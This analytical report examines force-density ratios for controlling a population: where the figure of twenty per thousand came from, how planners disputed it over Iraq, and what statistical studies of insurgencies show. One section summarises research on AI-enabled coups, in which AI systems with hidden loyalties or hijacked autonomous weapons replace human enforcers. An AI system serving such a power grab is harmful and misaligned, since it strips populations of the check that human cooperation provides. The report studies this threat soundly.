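# How many soldiers, police or machines it takes to control a country

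## What a force ratio is and why the AI debate uses it

A force ratio compares the number of armed personnel a ruler has with the population they control, the rebels they face or the ground they cover. Military planners use such ratios to estimate how large a force they would need to occupy or pacify a country. The figure people quote most often is twenty soldiers and police for every thousand inhabitants, which the American military adopted in its 2006 doctrine as a minimum for campaigns against insurgents. At that rate, a country of 50 million people would require a force of one million.

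The literature has several names for these people, including troops, security forces and counterinsurgents. This report uses "enforcer" for anyone who applies or threatens force for the ruler, whether soldier, police officer, militia member or guard. The number of enforcers also matters outside military planning, because a ruler who needs a million of them has to find that many people willing to do the work. Some recent writers on AI ask whether machines could do it instead.

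### Density, tie-down and space

Three ratios are in common use:

- Force density is the number of enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants.
- The tie-down ratio is the number of enforcers per insurgent.
- The force-to-space ratio is the number of enforcers per square kilometre.

In an invented country with 50 million inhabitants and 400,000 square kilometres of land, 15,000 insurgents are fighting the government. The government has 300,000 enforcers: 100,000 soldiers, 120,000 police and 80,000 part-time militia members. Its force density is 6 enforcers per thousand inhabitants, its tie-down ratio is 20 enforcers to 1 insurgent, and its force-to-space ratio is 0.75 enforcers per square kilometre.

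The government has less than a third of the enforcers it needs by the standard of twenty per thousand, but it looks safe by the tie-down ratio. The Dupuy Institute, an American research group that compiles data on past wars, analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations since 1945. It found that governments with more than ten enforcers per insurgent nearly always won, though some won with fewer.

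Most of the literature still uses density, largely for the reasons given in Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). A stability operation is the US military's term for keeping or restoring order in a country during or after a conflict. Most of the enforcers in such an operation never chase guerrillas. They guard villages, man checkpoints and cut off the food and information that civilians might give the rebels, and this work grows with the number of civilians. Quinlivan cites Richard Clutterbuck, who wrote about the British campaign in Malaya and in 1966 called the belief in a fixed tie-down ratio "a dangerous illusion". Insurgents also hide, so a government seldom knows how many it faces, but it usually has at least a rough census. A ruler who has not yet taken power has no insurgents to count. The rest of this report therefore mainly uses force density.

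The force-to-space ratio shows how thinly even a large force can be spread. *Boots on the Ground* (McGrath 2006), a historical study for the US Army, calculates it for the American war in the Philippines of 1899 to 1901. At its peak, the US force had 68,816 soldiers among seven million people, or 9.8 per thousand. If they had been spread evenly over the islands, there would have been about one soldier for every four square kilometres, but about half of them were on the main island, Luzon.

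### What goes into the count

Suppose the revolt in the invented country is confined to one region with ten million inhabitants. An analyst who counts only soldiers and divides by the whole population gets 2 per thousand. Another who also counts police and militia, and divides by the population of the rebellious region, gets 30 per thousand for the same force in the same year. Analysts of real campaigns have just as much choice about whom to count and which population to divide by, and much of the disagreement over how many enforcers a country takes comes from such choices.

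The choice of population usually matters most. The part of a country where the campaign is fought, which planners call the area of operations, is often much smaller than the whole. Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010), in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, a study for the US Defense Department, calculated peak densities for 41 campaigns both ways. Six of them show the spread:

| Campaign | Enforcers at peak | Per 1,000, whole country | Per 1,000, area of operations |
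|---|---|---|---|
| Malaya, 1948–1960 | 105,891 | 19 | 39 |
| Northern Ireland, 1968–1998 | 48,341 | 31 | 64 |
| Dhofar (Oman), 1965–1976 | 13,500 | 15 | 270 |
| Colombia, 1964–2009 | 306,000 | 7 | 40 |
| Argentina, 1969–1983 | 228,500 | 8 | 11 |
| Vietnam, 1965–1973 | 1,637,037 | 91 | 91 |

The right-hand column needs some care because Kneece and colleagues counted only the population in the area of operations but kept the whole force. Colombia's 306,000 enforcers are therefore all counted against fewer than eight million people, wherever in the country they were stationed. The "area" is also not always a place. For Malaya and Northern Ireland, they subtracted the Malay and Protestant majorities because they judged that the insurgents had no real hope of winning those groups over, which leaves a ratio of enforcers to the community the rebels came from.

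For northern Luzon, the centre of the Philippine revolt, McGrath instead counted only the soldiers in that region. There were 25,000 among two million people, or 12.5 per thousand. Dividing the entire American force by those two million would have given 34 per thousand. McGrath's method is closer to what a villager in northern Luzon would have seen, but it requires records of where the troops were, which nobody has for many wars.

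A force ratio also depends on the date chosen. Kneece and colleagues used the year each force was largest, which for Northern Ireland was 1972. Quinlivan used the level Britain kept up for more than 25 years, about 32,000, which gives 20 per thousand, compared with 31 at the peak. The peak is easier to find in the records, and it may be the right number if one hard year decided the war. The long-run level is a better guide to the force needed to hold a country for decades.

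The remaining choice is whom to count as an enforcer, and it greatly changes the ratio for Malaya, the campaign people cite most often for the figure of 20 per thousand inhabitants. In 1952 the British had close to 40,000 regular soldiers there, or about 7 per thousand. Quinlivan gets 20 by adding 29,800 regular police and 41,300 special constables. There was also a Home Guard of 210,000 villagers, not all of them armed or active at any one time, and including them raises the ratio to 58. Counting the Home Guard and also leaving the Malay majority out of the population, as Kneece and colleagues did, gives about 117.

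The same arithmetic became a political matter during the Iraq war. Peter Krause, in the MIT Center for International Studies' *Troop Levels in Stability Operations* (2007), put the coalition's 169,000 troops at 6.3 per thousand Iraqis. Adding the Iraqi army raised the ratio to 11.3, and adding the Iraqi police raised it to 18.4, nearly the recommended level. But the Iraqi numbers included units whether or not they were ready to fight, and Krause thought them probably too high. Only about 60,000 of the 152,000 Americans in the country were combat troops, or roughly 2 per thousand Iraqis. Support troops shouldn't simply be left out, since patrols soon stop without fuel, food and repairs, but a density that includes them is a poor guide to how many armed people an inhabitant is likely to meet.

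A foreign army also has to relieve its soldiers. Quinlivan calculated that an army can give each soldier two years between six-month tours if it keeps a fifth of its units in the field. The force ratio includes only the soldiers in the field, so sustaining it on this schedule takes an army five times as large. A government policing its own country avoids most of this burden because its police live at home.

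### Four situations behind one number

Quinlivan puts very different operations on a single scale, from one to more than ten security personnel per thousand inhabitants, and later writers have often done the same. The scale gives a useful sense of size, but it also makes it easy to apply a number from one situation to another where it doesn't fit.

Ordinary policing has the lowest force ratio. In the mid-1990s the United States had about 2.3 sworn police officers per thousand inhabitants, or 3.1 including the civilian staff of police departments, and Quinlivan found similar ratios in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. This is the benchmark for a country at peace, where nearly everyone obeys the law without seeing an officer that day. At 2.3 per thousand, a country of 50 million people would have about 115,000 officers, roughly a ninth of the number required under the rule of twenty. A similar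 ratio can be enough even when the population did not choose its rulers. The US Army's constabulary in its zone of occupied Germany had one member for every 450 Germans, or 2.2 per thousand, and Quinlivan judged it entirely adequate for keeping public order and controlling the black market.

Peacekeeping after a settlement can seem to need equally few troops, in this case because the parties have already agreed to stop fighting. The United Nations mission in Cambodia in the early 1990s also had about 2.2 per thousand. It supervised a ceasefire and ran an election, but it had no presence outside the larger towns and could not have coerced any of the armed factions. It also relied on some 60,000 Cambodian police, and counting them would bring the density to nearly 9 per thousand. The US Army manual that McGrath cites distinguishes peacekeeping, which involves patrols, buffer zones and truce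 supervision, from peace enforcement, in which troops push the warring sides apart and restore order. The American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965 was closer to enforcement and had 6.6 per thousand.

Counterinsurgency is a campaign by a government or an occupier against an armed movement that hides among the population. The figure of twenty enforcers per 1,000 residents applies to this kind of campaign, and Malaya and Northern Ireland are examples of it. The enforcers have to protect people who might cooperate with them and search for the people shooting at them, and they have to do both for years.

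The situation closest to the worry about AI is a government repressing its own people, and it is also the one with the least evidence. Argentina's "dirty war" is probably the nearest case among the 41. The military regime crushed its armed opponents in a brutal campaign with about 8 enforcers per thousand inhabitants, or 11 in the area of operations. In the Indian state of Punjab, where the government was fighting Sikh militants, Quinlivan counted 115,000 soldiers, paramilitaries and police among 20.2 million people, or 5.7 per thousand. Critics accused these forces of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. Both densities are well below twenty per thousand. But these governments, too, were fighting armed groups, so neither case shows how large a force it takes to control a hostile but unarmed population.

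This gap is hard to close because of how researchers choose their cases. Kneece and colleagues selected campaigns with the help of a list of insurgencies that includes a conflict only if the rebels used guerrilla methods and at least 1,000 people died in battle. (They added the Hungarian uprising of 1956 separately; the Soviet force there came to 17 per thousand.) If a dictatorship's subjects never take up arms, because they are afraid or see no chance of success, it does not appear in such data, however few police it employs. The published densities come from countries where deterrence had already failed, and they probably overstate what a ruler needs where deterrence works.

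### The question about machines

The fullest statement of this worry is *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. It observes that even dictators depend on soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their decisions and a workforce to keep the economy going, and that each of these groups can withhold its help. It argues that sufficiently capable AI would end that dependence, because a leader could replace these people with systems loyal to one person. This would take AI well beyond that of 2025, able to control robots that fully replace human soldiers. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, similarly claims that a small group might use AI workforces to seize a government without help from any other people.

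Both organisations point out that a few battalions, each usually of 500 to 1,000 soldiers, have sometimes been enough for a coup. That is far fewer than the million enforcers in the opening example, but staging a coup is a different task from controlling a country. A few battalions can take a capital if the rest of the army stays in its barracks, and the next morning the country still has its police, courts and garrisons. If those people keep working for the new ruler, the ruler still depends on their cooperation. If they refuse, or the ruler dismisses them, something else has to do their work across the whole country, and then it matters a great deal whether the requirement is 2 per thousand or 20.

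The sceptic replies that software can be copied at almost no cost, but a force large enough to police a country would need a great many robots, each built in a factory. Forethought agrees that building a significant military force today takes many people a long time, and that others would notice and stop it. But it argues that AI able to automate both design and manufacturing would make those people unnecessary too. It adds that most of the routes to a coup it describes do not require a secret factory. In these, a state has already bought autonomous weapons for its own armed forces, and someone gains control of them through the chain of command, a hidden loyalty in the software or hacking.

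Those are shorter routes to power, but they leave open how many machines the state would have bought and whether weapons designed to fight another army could do police work. An autonomous unit is a ground robot, drone or fixed system that does an enforcement task without continuous human steering. One unit need not replace exactly one enforcer, since it might watch a street day and night but be useless for questioning a witness. A fair comparison therefore has to go task by task, and the natural measure is the enforcer-year, the work one human enforcer does in a year.

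## Where the figure of twenty per thousand came from

The figure of twenty enforcers per thousand inhabitants entered military planning through a 1995 article. Until then, officers who fought guerrillas mostly counted enforcers per insurgent, and the usual rule was at least ten to one. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency*, a short history of such rules, gives no clear origin for this one but links it to the British campaign in Malaya. Sir Robert Thompson, a British staff officer there, later said that a journalist had invented the rule of thumb, which the Institute's account gives as twenty troops per 1,000 insurgents. That must be a slip, because the insurgents would outnumber the troops by fifty to one. If Thompson meant 1,000 inhabitants, the number twenty is a generation older than the research people now cite for it.

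A force can look ample by one kind of rule and far too small by the other, as in the invented country. A planner who switches rules needs good evidence for the new number, and at first the evidence came from two British campaigns.

### Quinlivan's six operations

James Quinlivan worked at RAND, a nonprofit research institution that runs a centre for the US Army. In his 1995 article, he states that he describes each of his examples, and he describes six: occupied Germany, Cambodia, Punjab, the Dominican Republic, Malaya and Northern Ireland. Force levels came to about twenty per thousand inhabitants only in the last two, both British campaigns. Later writers often describe the article as a study that found a threshold. The Dupuy Institute, for instance, writes that Quinlivan looked at 13 cases and concluded that success required twenty troops per thousand inhabitants.

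The article sorts the operations into three bands, one to four per thousand, four to ten, and above ten, and does not name twenty as a requirement either. Quinlivan calls the cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and warns that the operations did not always succeed. He claims that a government or an intervening army cannot restore order without enough enforcers, though having enough does not guarantee success.

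Quinlivan was mainly concerned with the size of the US Army. Populations in poor countries had grown quickly while Western armies had shrunk, and he wanted to show how soon an intervention would exhaust the available infantry. He calculated that, at ten per thousand, a city of one million people could tie up about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions. Many countries were therefore too populous for outsiders to stabilise. This argument works as well at ten per thousand as at twenty, so he did not need to establish the exact threshold.

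### The dispute over Iraq

The number became politically important when the United States prepared to invade Iraq, a country of about 25 million people. Kozelka (2009), in a US Army monograph that shares the title *Boots on the Ground* with McGrath's study, describes how much planners disagreed about the number of troops needed. A 1998 plan for war with Iraq called for 385,000 troops. Many military planners expected to need 275,000 Americans for the occupation alone, but Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted no more than about 125,000.

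On 25 February 2003 Senator Carl Levin asked the Army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, how many troops the operation would need. Shinseki answered, "Something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers." Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, told the House Budget Committee that the estimate was "wildly off the mark" and that it was hard to see why keeping order after the war would take more troops than the war itself.

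The disagreement over numbers came from a disagreement about how Iraqis would behave. According to Kozelka, senior Pentagon officials expected neither a collapse of Iraqi government nor a large insurgency. The Pentagon's low estimate depended on Iraqi police and officials continuing to work for whoever was in charge. With that cooperation, a small foreign force might have been enough, but the country fell into disorder after the invasion.

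Shinseki's answer contained no ratio. McGrath interprets it as 300,000 soldiers, or 11.8 per thousand Iraqis. That is well short of twenty, although people often cite Shinseki's estimate and the rule together as if they matched. McGrath also points out that Shinseki had earlier commanded the NATO force in Bosnia. The American Interest's *The Numbers Racket* (2006) argues that opponents of the war had used troop numbers to draw attention to its cost, and that critics later treated Shinseki's estimate as the number of troops that should have been sent. General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, told Congress in 2006 that Shinseki had been right that a larger force, including more Iraqis, was needed straight after the invasion.

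The figure of 500,000 came from an update Quinlivan published in RAND's magazine in the summer of 2003, after the occupation had begun. Belton's blog post *Three Not-So-Easy Pieces, Cont'd* (2003) quoted the update at length. Quinlivan now made the stronger claim that successful strategies for controlling a population had required at least twenty soldiers and police per thousand inhabitants. For Iraq's 25 million people, he wrote, this meant 500,000 foreign troops, more than three times the number then in the country. Giving them two years between tours would require a pool of 2.5 million. He considered such numbers plainly out of reach and concluded that Iraq needed its own security forces quickly.

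In Malaya and Northern Ireland, the twenty per thousand included local police, but the calculation for Iraq treated all 500,000 as foreign soldiers. Police and special constables made up nearly two-thirds of the Malayan force. With the same mix, Iraq would have had about 180,000 regular soldiers and 320,000 police. The foreign force in Iraq peaked at 184,500 in January 2005, so the coalition had roughly as many soldiers per inhabitant as the British had in Malaya, but far fewer effective local police. By McGrath's account, no Iraqi unit had yet taken over an area from foreign troops.

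### Bosnia and Kosovo

Quinlivan's update also added two cases to the British pair. NATO's first force in Bosnia, he wrote, had more than 20 soldiers per thousand inhabitants, and its force in Kosovo began slightly above 20. After five years the density in Bosnia had fallen below ten. These two operations and the two British campaigns carry most of the weight of the rule, and McGrath's later calculations, which include working local forces, differ for two of the three cases that he also examined:

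| Operation | Whom Quinlivan counted | Quinlivan, per 1,000 | McGrath, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaya, 1952 | Soldiers, police, special constables | about 20 | 24.7 |
| Northern Ireland | Soldiers and police | about 20 | not studied |
| Bosnia, first NATO force | Foreign soldiers | more than 20 | 15.7 |
| Kosovo, first NATO force | Foreign soldiers | slightly above 20 | 21.1 |

The gap for Bosnia probably comes mostly from the population figure. The force began with about 60,000 troops, according to the Wilson Center's *Iraq through the Lens of Bosnia and Kosovo* (2003). That would be 20 troops per thousand inhabitants if the population was three million, and about 15 if it was the 3.9 million implied by McGrath's tables. Analysts could reasonably disagree about how many people were left in Bosnia, because the war had driven more than a million from their homes.

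A harder problem is that the Balkan densities reflect how many soldiers NATO sent, which may have been more than the task required. McGrath observes that it is easy to send more than enough troops to a small country. In Kosovo the US Army contributed roughly a brigade (several thousand soldiers), yet the whole force reached 21 soldiers per thousand inhabitants. He therefore advises readers to take high densities from small operations "with a grain of salt". Planners also tend to prepare for resistance that may never come. They planned for 56 soldiers per thousand inhabitants in occupied Austria after the Second World War, but the army sent about 11.

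The best argument that the extra soldiers helped came from RAND the same year. In *America's Role in Nation-Building*, Dobbins and colleagues (2003) compared seven American-led operations after wars or state collapse: Germany, Japan, Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan. They calculated the number of soldiers per thousand inhabitants and counted foreign police separately. The forces in Bosnia and Kosovo started at 18.6 and 20 per thousand and suffered no combat deaths after the fighting ended. The forces in Somalia and Afghanistan, which were much smaller relative to the population, lost 43 and 30 soldiers. Dobbins and colleagues concluded that the more troops there were relative to the population, the fewer casualties they suffered and inflicted.

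Japan does not fit the pattern, because the occupying force had no combat deaths despite having only about five soldiers per thousand inhabitants. Dobbins and colleagues attribute this to Japan's total defeat and the willing help of its existing authorities, which suggests that the state of the country mattered at least as much as the size of the force. In Afghanistan, the force was small, but American troops were also still fighting al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations, and researchers later tested the relationship on many more campaigns.

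Dobbins and colleagues did not recommend a particular density, but one was soon derived from their cases. *A Formula for Iraq*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of an article by James Dobbins, says that matching Kosovo's level of troops would require 526,000 in Iraq through 2005. This figure is close to Quinlivan's 500,000 but does not independently support it, because both calculations multiply Iraq's population by roughly the same number, and Kosovo was one of the cases behind each.

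### McGrath's thirteen

In 2006 John McGrath, a historian at a US Army research institute, checked the rule against seven operations he considered successful: the Philippines, Germany, Austria, Japan, Malaya, Bosnia and Kosovo. The intervening troops alone averaged 10.8 per thousand people, and only Kosovo reached twenty. When he added local forces doing operational work, the average rose to 13.26, which he proposed as a starting point for planners. He suggested that about 4 of the 13 should do ordinary police work, because that was the average number of police per thousand people in the large American cities he studied.

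McGrath had several objections to Quinlivan's derivation. Most sources put the number of British troops in Malaya closer to 30,000 than to Quinlivan's 40,000. Quinlivan also treated local forces inconsistently. In 1995 he included them for Malaya, but in 2003 he left them out for Iraq. He counted Malayan police as equal to soldiers, although British commanders at the time insisted that police could not replace troops. McGrath still thought it right to include police, because densities varied less between operations when he did. He concluded that twenty per thousand was too high a benchmark.

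Correcting the Malayan troop numbers makes little difference. With 30,000 soldiers instead of 40,000, Quinlivan's population figure gives 18 per thousand. McGrath used an earlier population estimate that was about 700,000 lower, which raises the density to 21. He also counted more local forces, which is why the table shows 24.7. The inconsistency over Iraq is a more serious objection, because it turned a requirement that local people could largely meet into one for half a million foreigners.

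McGrath's average covers seven operations but uses ten densities, because he entered three operations twice, with separate densities for the Philippines as a whole and northern Luzon, the first and second years in Germany, and the first and second NATO forces in Bosnia. Counting each operation once, at its higher density, raises the average to about 15.5. About three-quarters of the increase from 10.8 to 13.26 comes from Malaya, where local forces raise the density from 6 to 25. Only the Philippines and Malaya were counterinsurgencies. The others were occupations of defeated countries or peacekeeping missions, so the average mixes tasks that no single force would face together.

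He also gives the average as 91.82 inhabitants per soldier, which does not match 13.26 soldiers per thousand inhabitants, or one soldier for every 75. He averaged the two sets of ratios separately, and averages calculated this way generally do not convert into each other. The difference affects his verdict on Iraq. Using 91.82, he expected a force of about 278,000 and found that the coalition's troops and an estimated 78,000 contractors fell only 15,000 short. At 13.26 per thousand, the expected force is 338,000 and the shortfall is about 76,000.

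### How twenty became doctrine

In December 2006 the US Army and Marine Corps published a new counterinsurgency manual, FM 3-24. It rejects any fixed ratio of enforcers to insurgents and recommends density, the number of enforcers relative to residents, as a better gauge. As the Dupuy Institute quotes it, the manual states that most recommendations fall between 20 and 25 "counterinsurgents" per thousand residents of the area of operations, and that people often consider twenty the minimum. The count includes the host country's soldiers and police as well as foreign forces. The manual adds that any such calculation depends heavily on the situation.

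The manual's sentence about the range closely resembles one in McGrath's study, which appeared earlier that year. McGrath also reports that most recommendations lie between 20 and 25 and that the lower figure is the unofficial standard or minimum. He cites Quinlivan's two articles and a few pieces of journalism and policy commentary, including ones from the *Washington Post* and the *Washington Monthly*. The manual may have taken the range from McGrath or from a source he also used. It presents the figure as common opinion, although McGrath had reported it in order to dispute it.

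The population in the ratio also changed. Quinlivan had divided by everyone in Malaya and Northern Ireland, while the manual's ratio covers only residents of the area of operations. In the invented country, where the revolt is confined to ten million people, this cuts the minimum from a million enforcers to 200,000. The British campaigns do not support the smaller requirement. Kneece and colleagues use a narrower population for Malaya, which roughly doubles the density there, so a planner who wants to copy the British example within an area of operations should start from nearly forty per thousand.

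American doctrine soon moved away from the number. A 2009 manual for all the US armed services kept density as a measure but omitted the figure of twenty. It advised commanders who could not get enough troops to consider limited aims or a longer campaign. The revisions of 2013 and 2014 dropped both density and the tie-down ratio. The Dupuy Institute thinks this was probably because researchers had examined the link between force size and outcome more carefully by then. The rule still had defenders outside the manuals. Kozelka concluded in 2009 that the chances of success improve as a force approaches twenty per thousand, though he based this on detailed studies of only Malaya and Iraq.

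### Gaza and Iran

Gaza has about 2.2 million people, so twenty per thousand would mean 44,000 enforcers. The February 2026 plan for an international stabilization force there provides for 20,000 troops and 12,000 police, or 14.5 per thousand. That is below the 2006 manual's minimum and slightly above McGrath's average. The troops alone come to 9 per thousand, so the plan depends heavily on the police arriving and doing their jobs. A force of only 6,000 troops would come to 2.7 per thousand, barely more than the United Nations mission in Cambodia had.

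For Iran, with roughly 90 million people, the rule gives 1.8 million enforcers and McGrath's average gives about 1.2 million. Neither number accounts for how many Iranians would resist an occupier or work for one. If the 1.8 million were all foreign soldiers with two years between six-month tours, the occupying powers would need nine million soldiers in total. Even McGrath's lower density would require six million, so Quinlivan's warning that some countries are too populous for outsiders to stabilise does not depend on the figure of twenty.

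## What past campaigns show about numbers and outcomes

Governments with more enforcers per inhabitant (a higher force density) have generally done better against insurgents, but the two fullest statistical studies differ on how much better. In 2010, Kneece and colleagues calculated force density for 41 campaigns and found that denser forces were much less likely to suffer military defeat. *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), Jeffrey Friedman's study of 171 campaigns, found that higher density raised the chance of winning only slightly. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a force can avoid defeat without winning. The result about defeat also depends heavily on how researchers score a handful of wars.

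Before the Iraq war, the large databases of insurgencies lacked detailed troop numbers. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II*, a survey of the research that followed, describes how the American and British governments paid to have these numbers collected. The Institute collected much of the American data itself. In 2008 it began turning its material on 102 conflicts into a database for the Center for Army Analysis, a research office of the US Army. Kneece and colleagues used this database, and so did the Center's own analysts in two studies. The three studies still reached different conclusions, so much of the disagreement comes from how researchers selected and scored the cases.

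### Forty-one campaigns and one curve

The Army's database covers conflicts for which information was available, so these conflicts may not be typical. Kneece and colleagues dropped Morocco's war in Western Sahara, where a density of 655 per thousand would have outweighed the other figures. They took the peak density in the area of operations for each of their 41 campaigns. They judged that the government's side won 18 and lost 14, and that 9 were indecisive.

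They then treated every outcome except a loss as a success and fitted a logistic regression, which draws an S-shaped curve through yes-or-no results. For a density of d enforcers per thousand inhabitants, the curve is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −0.766 + 0.047d

The probability of success is 50% at a density of about 16 per thousand and reaches 75% at about 40. When the model included four other variables, density had a p-value of 0.011, meaning that if density made no difference, a link at least this strong would appear by chance about once in 90 tries. Kneece and colleagues concluded that 20 per thousand was a reasonable but risky minimum, and that a government wanting high confidence might need 40 to 50.

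Their data support the minimum better than the higher target. The study's summary compares campaigns at different densities, but its counts contradict each other. It reports four losses among 25 campaigns above twenty per thousand. It then splits the same campaigns into a group of eight with four failures and a group of 18 with three, which makes 26 campaigns and seven failures. The list of campaigns in the study's appendix gives these totals:

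| Enforcers per 1,000 in the area of operations | Campaigns | Wins | Indecisive | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 to under 40 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 or more | 16 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Governments avoided defeat in 38% of the campaigns with force densities below 20, 89% of those between 20 and 40, and 81% of those at 40 or above. The summary says only half the campaigns between 20 and 40 succeeded, probably because it counts only outright wins there, while its 83% for denser forces must include indecisive outcomes. When outcomes are counted the same way, campaigns at 40 or above did no better than those between 20 and 40. The advice to aim for 40 to 50 comes from the fitted curve, whose mathematical form makes it keep rising.

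A minimum of 15 per thousand fits the record as well as the rule of thumb's minimum of twenty. Six campaigns had densities between 15.5 and 28 per thousand (Yemen, the Philippines, Hungary, Guatemala, Angola after independence and El Salvador), and in all six the government's side avoided defeat. The large difference between campaigns below and above twenty is therefore not evidence that the threshold is twenty rather than 15.

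Some of the inputs are also doubtful. The appendix lists 550,000 enforcers for Peru and a density of 43 in the area of operations, but another table in the same study lists a density of 12, which implies about 150,000 enforcers. One of these is presumably a typing error. If the lower number is right, Peru becomes a win at low density instead of high density, which weakens the pattern.

### Which wars count as defeats

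Kneece and colleagues say the link they found between force density and success is not robust. It depends on dividing force size by the population of the area of operations, counting indecisive outcomes as successes, and scoring several disputed wars as indecisive. If any one of these choices changes, the link is no longer statistically significant.

Using the area of operations is easy to defend, although drawing its boundary decades later takes judgement. Counting indecisive outcomes as successes matters more. When Kneece and colleagues tested for outright wins, the p-value for density rose to 0.251, so chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about a quarter of the time.

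The scoring of disputed wars is the weakest point. Five research groups had scored many of the same conflicts. Of the 36 conflicts that at least four groups scored, the groups agreed completely on only 11, one group dissented on 12, and opinion was divided on the other 13. Kneece and colleagues write that their result depends on classifying as indecisive five wars that many others call failures. Judging by their notes, these are the French war in Algeria, the Portuguese wars in Angola and Mozambique, Indonesia's war in East Timor and the American war in Vietnam.

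All five campaigns had force densities above 30 per thousand. If they count as losses, governments lost 10 of 16 campaigns with densities below 20, 4 of 9 between 20 and 40, and 5 of 16 at 40 or above. Governments with thinner forces still lost more often, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

Kneece and colleagues also score colonial wars inconsistently. They call the wars in Angola, Mozambique and Algeria indecisive, largely because politics rather than the guerrillas' military strength settled them. Portugal controlled most of Angola and Mozambique when its regime fell in 1974 and the new government gave the colonies up, and France had sharply reduced the insurgents' operations in Algeria before it left. But Kneece and colleagues score Morocco and Tunisia as losses, although France granted both independence after limited fighting and the insurgents did not take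 power in either country. They note that a stricter definition of insurgency might exclude these two cases. The three indecisive wars had densities of 32 to 57, and the two losses had 13 and 14, so treating all five alike would weaken the link between density and success.

The American war in Vietnam is the clearest example of how much a study's findings can depend on how it scores a single war. The government's side had 91 enforcers per thousand at its peak in 1969, though another table in the study gives 63, still three times the rule of thumb. Kneece and colleagues score the outcome as indecisive because historians still debate it. Some argue that the revised American strategy had effectively shut down the guerrilla war, so that North Vietnam had to invade with a conventional army. Most of the other research groups score the war as a failure.

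Vietnam is better counted as a failure of control, because the South Vietnamese government fell in 1975. Supporters of a high ratio of enforcers to population can fairly argue that enforcers among the population are not meant to stop an invading army. Even so, Vietnam is poor evidence that such a ratio makes a government secure.

Three other campaigns failed, even by the study's own scoring, with force levels above 40 per thousand: Aden at 50, Guinea-Bissau at 52 and Russia's first war in Chechnya at 54. The British had plenty of troops in Aden but faced a very unfavourable political situation, and nationalist insurgents took power shortly after the British left. Kneece and colleagues attribute the Portuguese defeat in Guinea-Bissau mainly to united and skilful insurgent leaders and swampy terrain.

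### Friedman's 171 campaigns

Friedman started with Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson's list of insurgencies since the First World War. According to the Dupuy Institute, he used 400 additional sources to add the size of the forces on both sides and the population and size of the area where each campaign took place. He counted a campaign as a success only if the government won outright, which happened in 36% of them.

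One study compared the usual ways of measuring manpower. It found no detectable link between outcomes and either the total number of troops or the number per square kilometre. The tie-down ratio, the number of troops per insurgent, was linked to outcomes only after adjustment for other features of the wars. The number of troops per inhabitant in the area of operations was the best predictor, and governments with more troops by this measure won more often.

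The effect was small, however. Going from 5 to 80 enforcers per thousand raised the predicted chance of success by less than 15 percentage points. Friedman also tested ten possible thresholds and found that none of them mattered, so his data did not support treating twenty per thousand as a threshold.

The invented country shows how far apart the two studies are. A density of twenty in its rebellious region of ten million people would take 200,000 enforcers. In the curve fitted by Kneece and colleagues, z is −0.766 + 0.047 × 20, or 0.174, which gives a 54% chance of avoiding defeat. Friedman's simplest model is a probit, a close relative of logistic regression that uses the normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) to turn a score into a probability:

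probability of an outright win = Φ(−0.548 + 3.102t)

Here t is the number of troops per inhabitant, so twenty per thousand is 0.020, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the number in brackets. The score is −0.486, and the chance of winning is 31%. The same calculation at other densities gives:

| Enforcers per 1,000 | Enforcers in the region | Not defeated (Kneece and colleagues) | Outright win (Friedman's simplest model) |
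|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50,000 | 37% | 30% |
| 20 | 200,000 | 54% | 31% |
| 40 | 400,000 | 75% | 34% |
| 80 | 800,000 | 95% | 38% |

A ruler who trusted the first curve would have a strong reason to double the force from 200,000 to 400,000, because doing so would raise the chance of avoiding defeat by 21 percentage points. In Friedman's model, the same increase would raise the chance of winning by about two points.

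The levels in the two columns differ partly because a war that ends in stalemate or compromise counts as a success in one column but not in the other. Both slopes could also be right, because a large force might prevent defeat without ending the revolt. That would fit the finding by Kneece and colleagues that density had no significant link with outright wins.

The more optimistic curve is a poor guide for a ruler who only wants to stay in power. In five of the nine indecisive cases (Algeria, Angola, Mozambique, Namibia and East Timor), the ruling power eventually gave up the territory. Vietnam was also one of the nine. In Nicaragua, the Sandinista government agreed to free elections as part of a settlement with the rebels and lost power in them. The study's definition makes more sense for an army that wants to know whether its soldiers will be beaten in the field.

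### Counting insurgents instead

Several other researchers found that the number of enforcers per insurgent predicted outcomes better than density did. Andrew Hossack led a study at the British defence ministry's research laboratory that analysed 34 conflicts since the First World War. It found that governments with ten enforcers per insurgent had a 47% chance of military success, and those with a hundred had a 77% chance. Each tenfold increase in the ratio therefore added 30 points, a modest gain for a government that would have to multiply its army by ten.

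The Dupuy Institute found that governments almost always won with more than ten enforcers per insurgent, but it found no correlation between density and outcome in its 83 cases. The ratio of enforcers to insurgents made little difference when an insurgency had only a limited political or ideological basis. Against broadly popular insurgencies, governments lost every time they had five or fewer enforcers per insurgent and about half the time with six to ten. They won three-quarters of the time when they had at least ten.

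The invented country has twenty enforcers per insurgent. At that ratio, the Dupuy Institute's broad result implies that victory is almost certain, or about 75% likely if the revolt is popular. Hossack's figures imply a chance of about 56%. The studies used different cases and different definitions of success, so they could both describe their own data correctly, but a planner would have little idea which to use.

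Martin Libicki at RAND examined 89 insurgencies since the Second World War and found that insurgents won less often when the government heavily outnumbered them, but he thought the relationship "not particularly strong". In 2009, Justine Blaho and Lisa Kaiser at the Center for Army Analysis tested 34 variables on 74 conflicts and found 11 that correlated significantly with the outcome, including the ratio of enforcers to insurgents in the peak year. They dropped density from their model because it did not correlate significantly.

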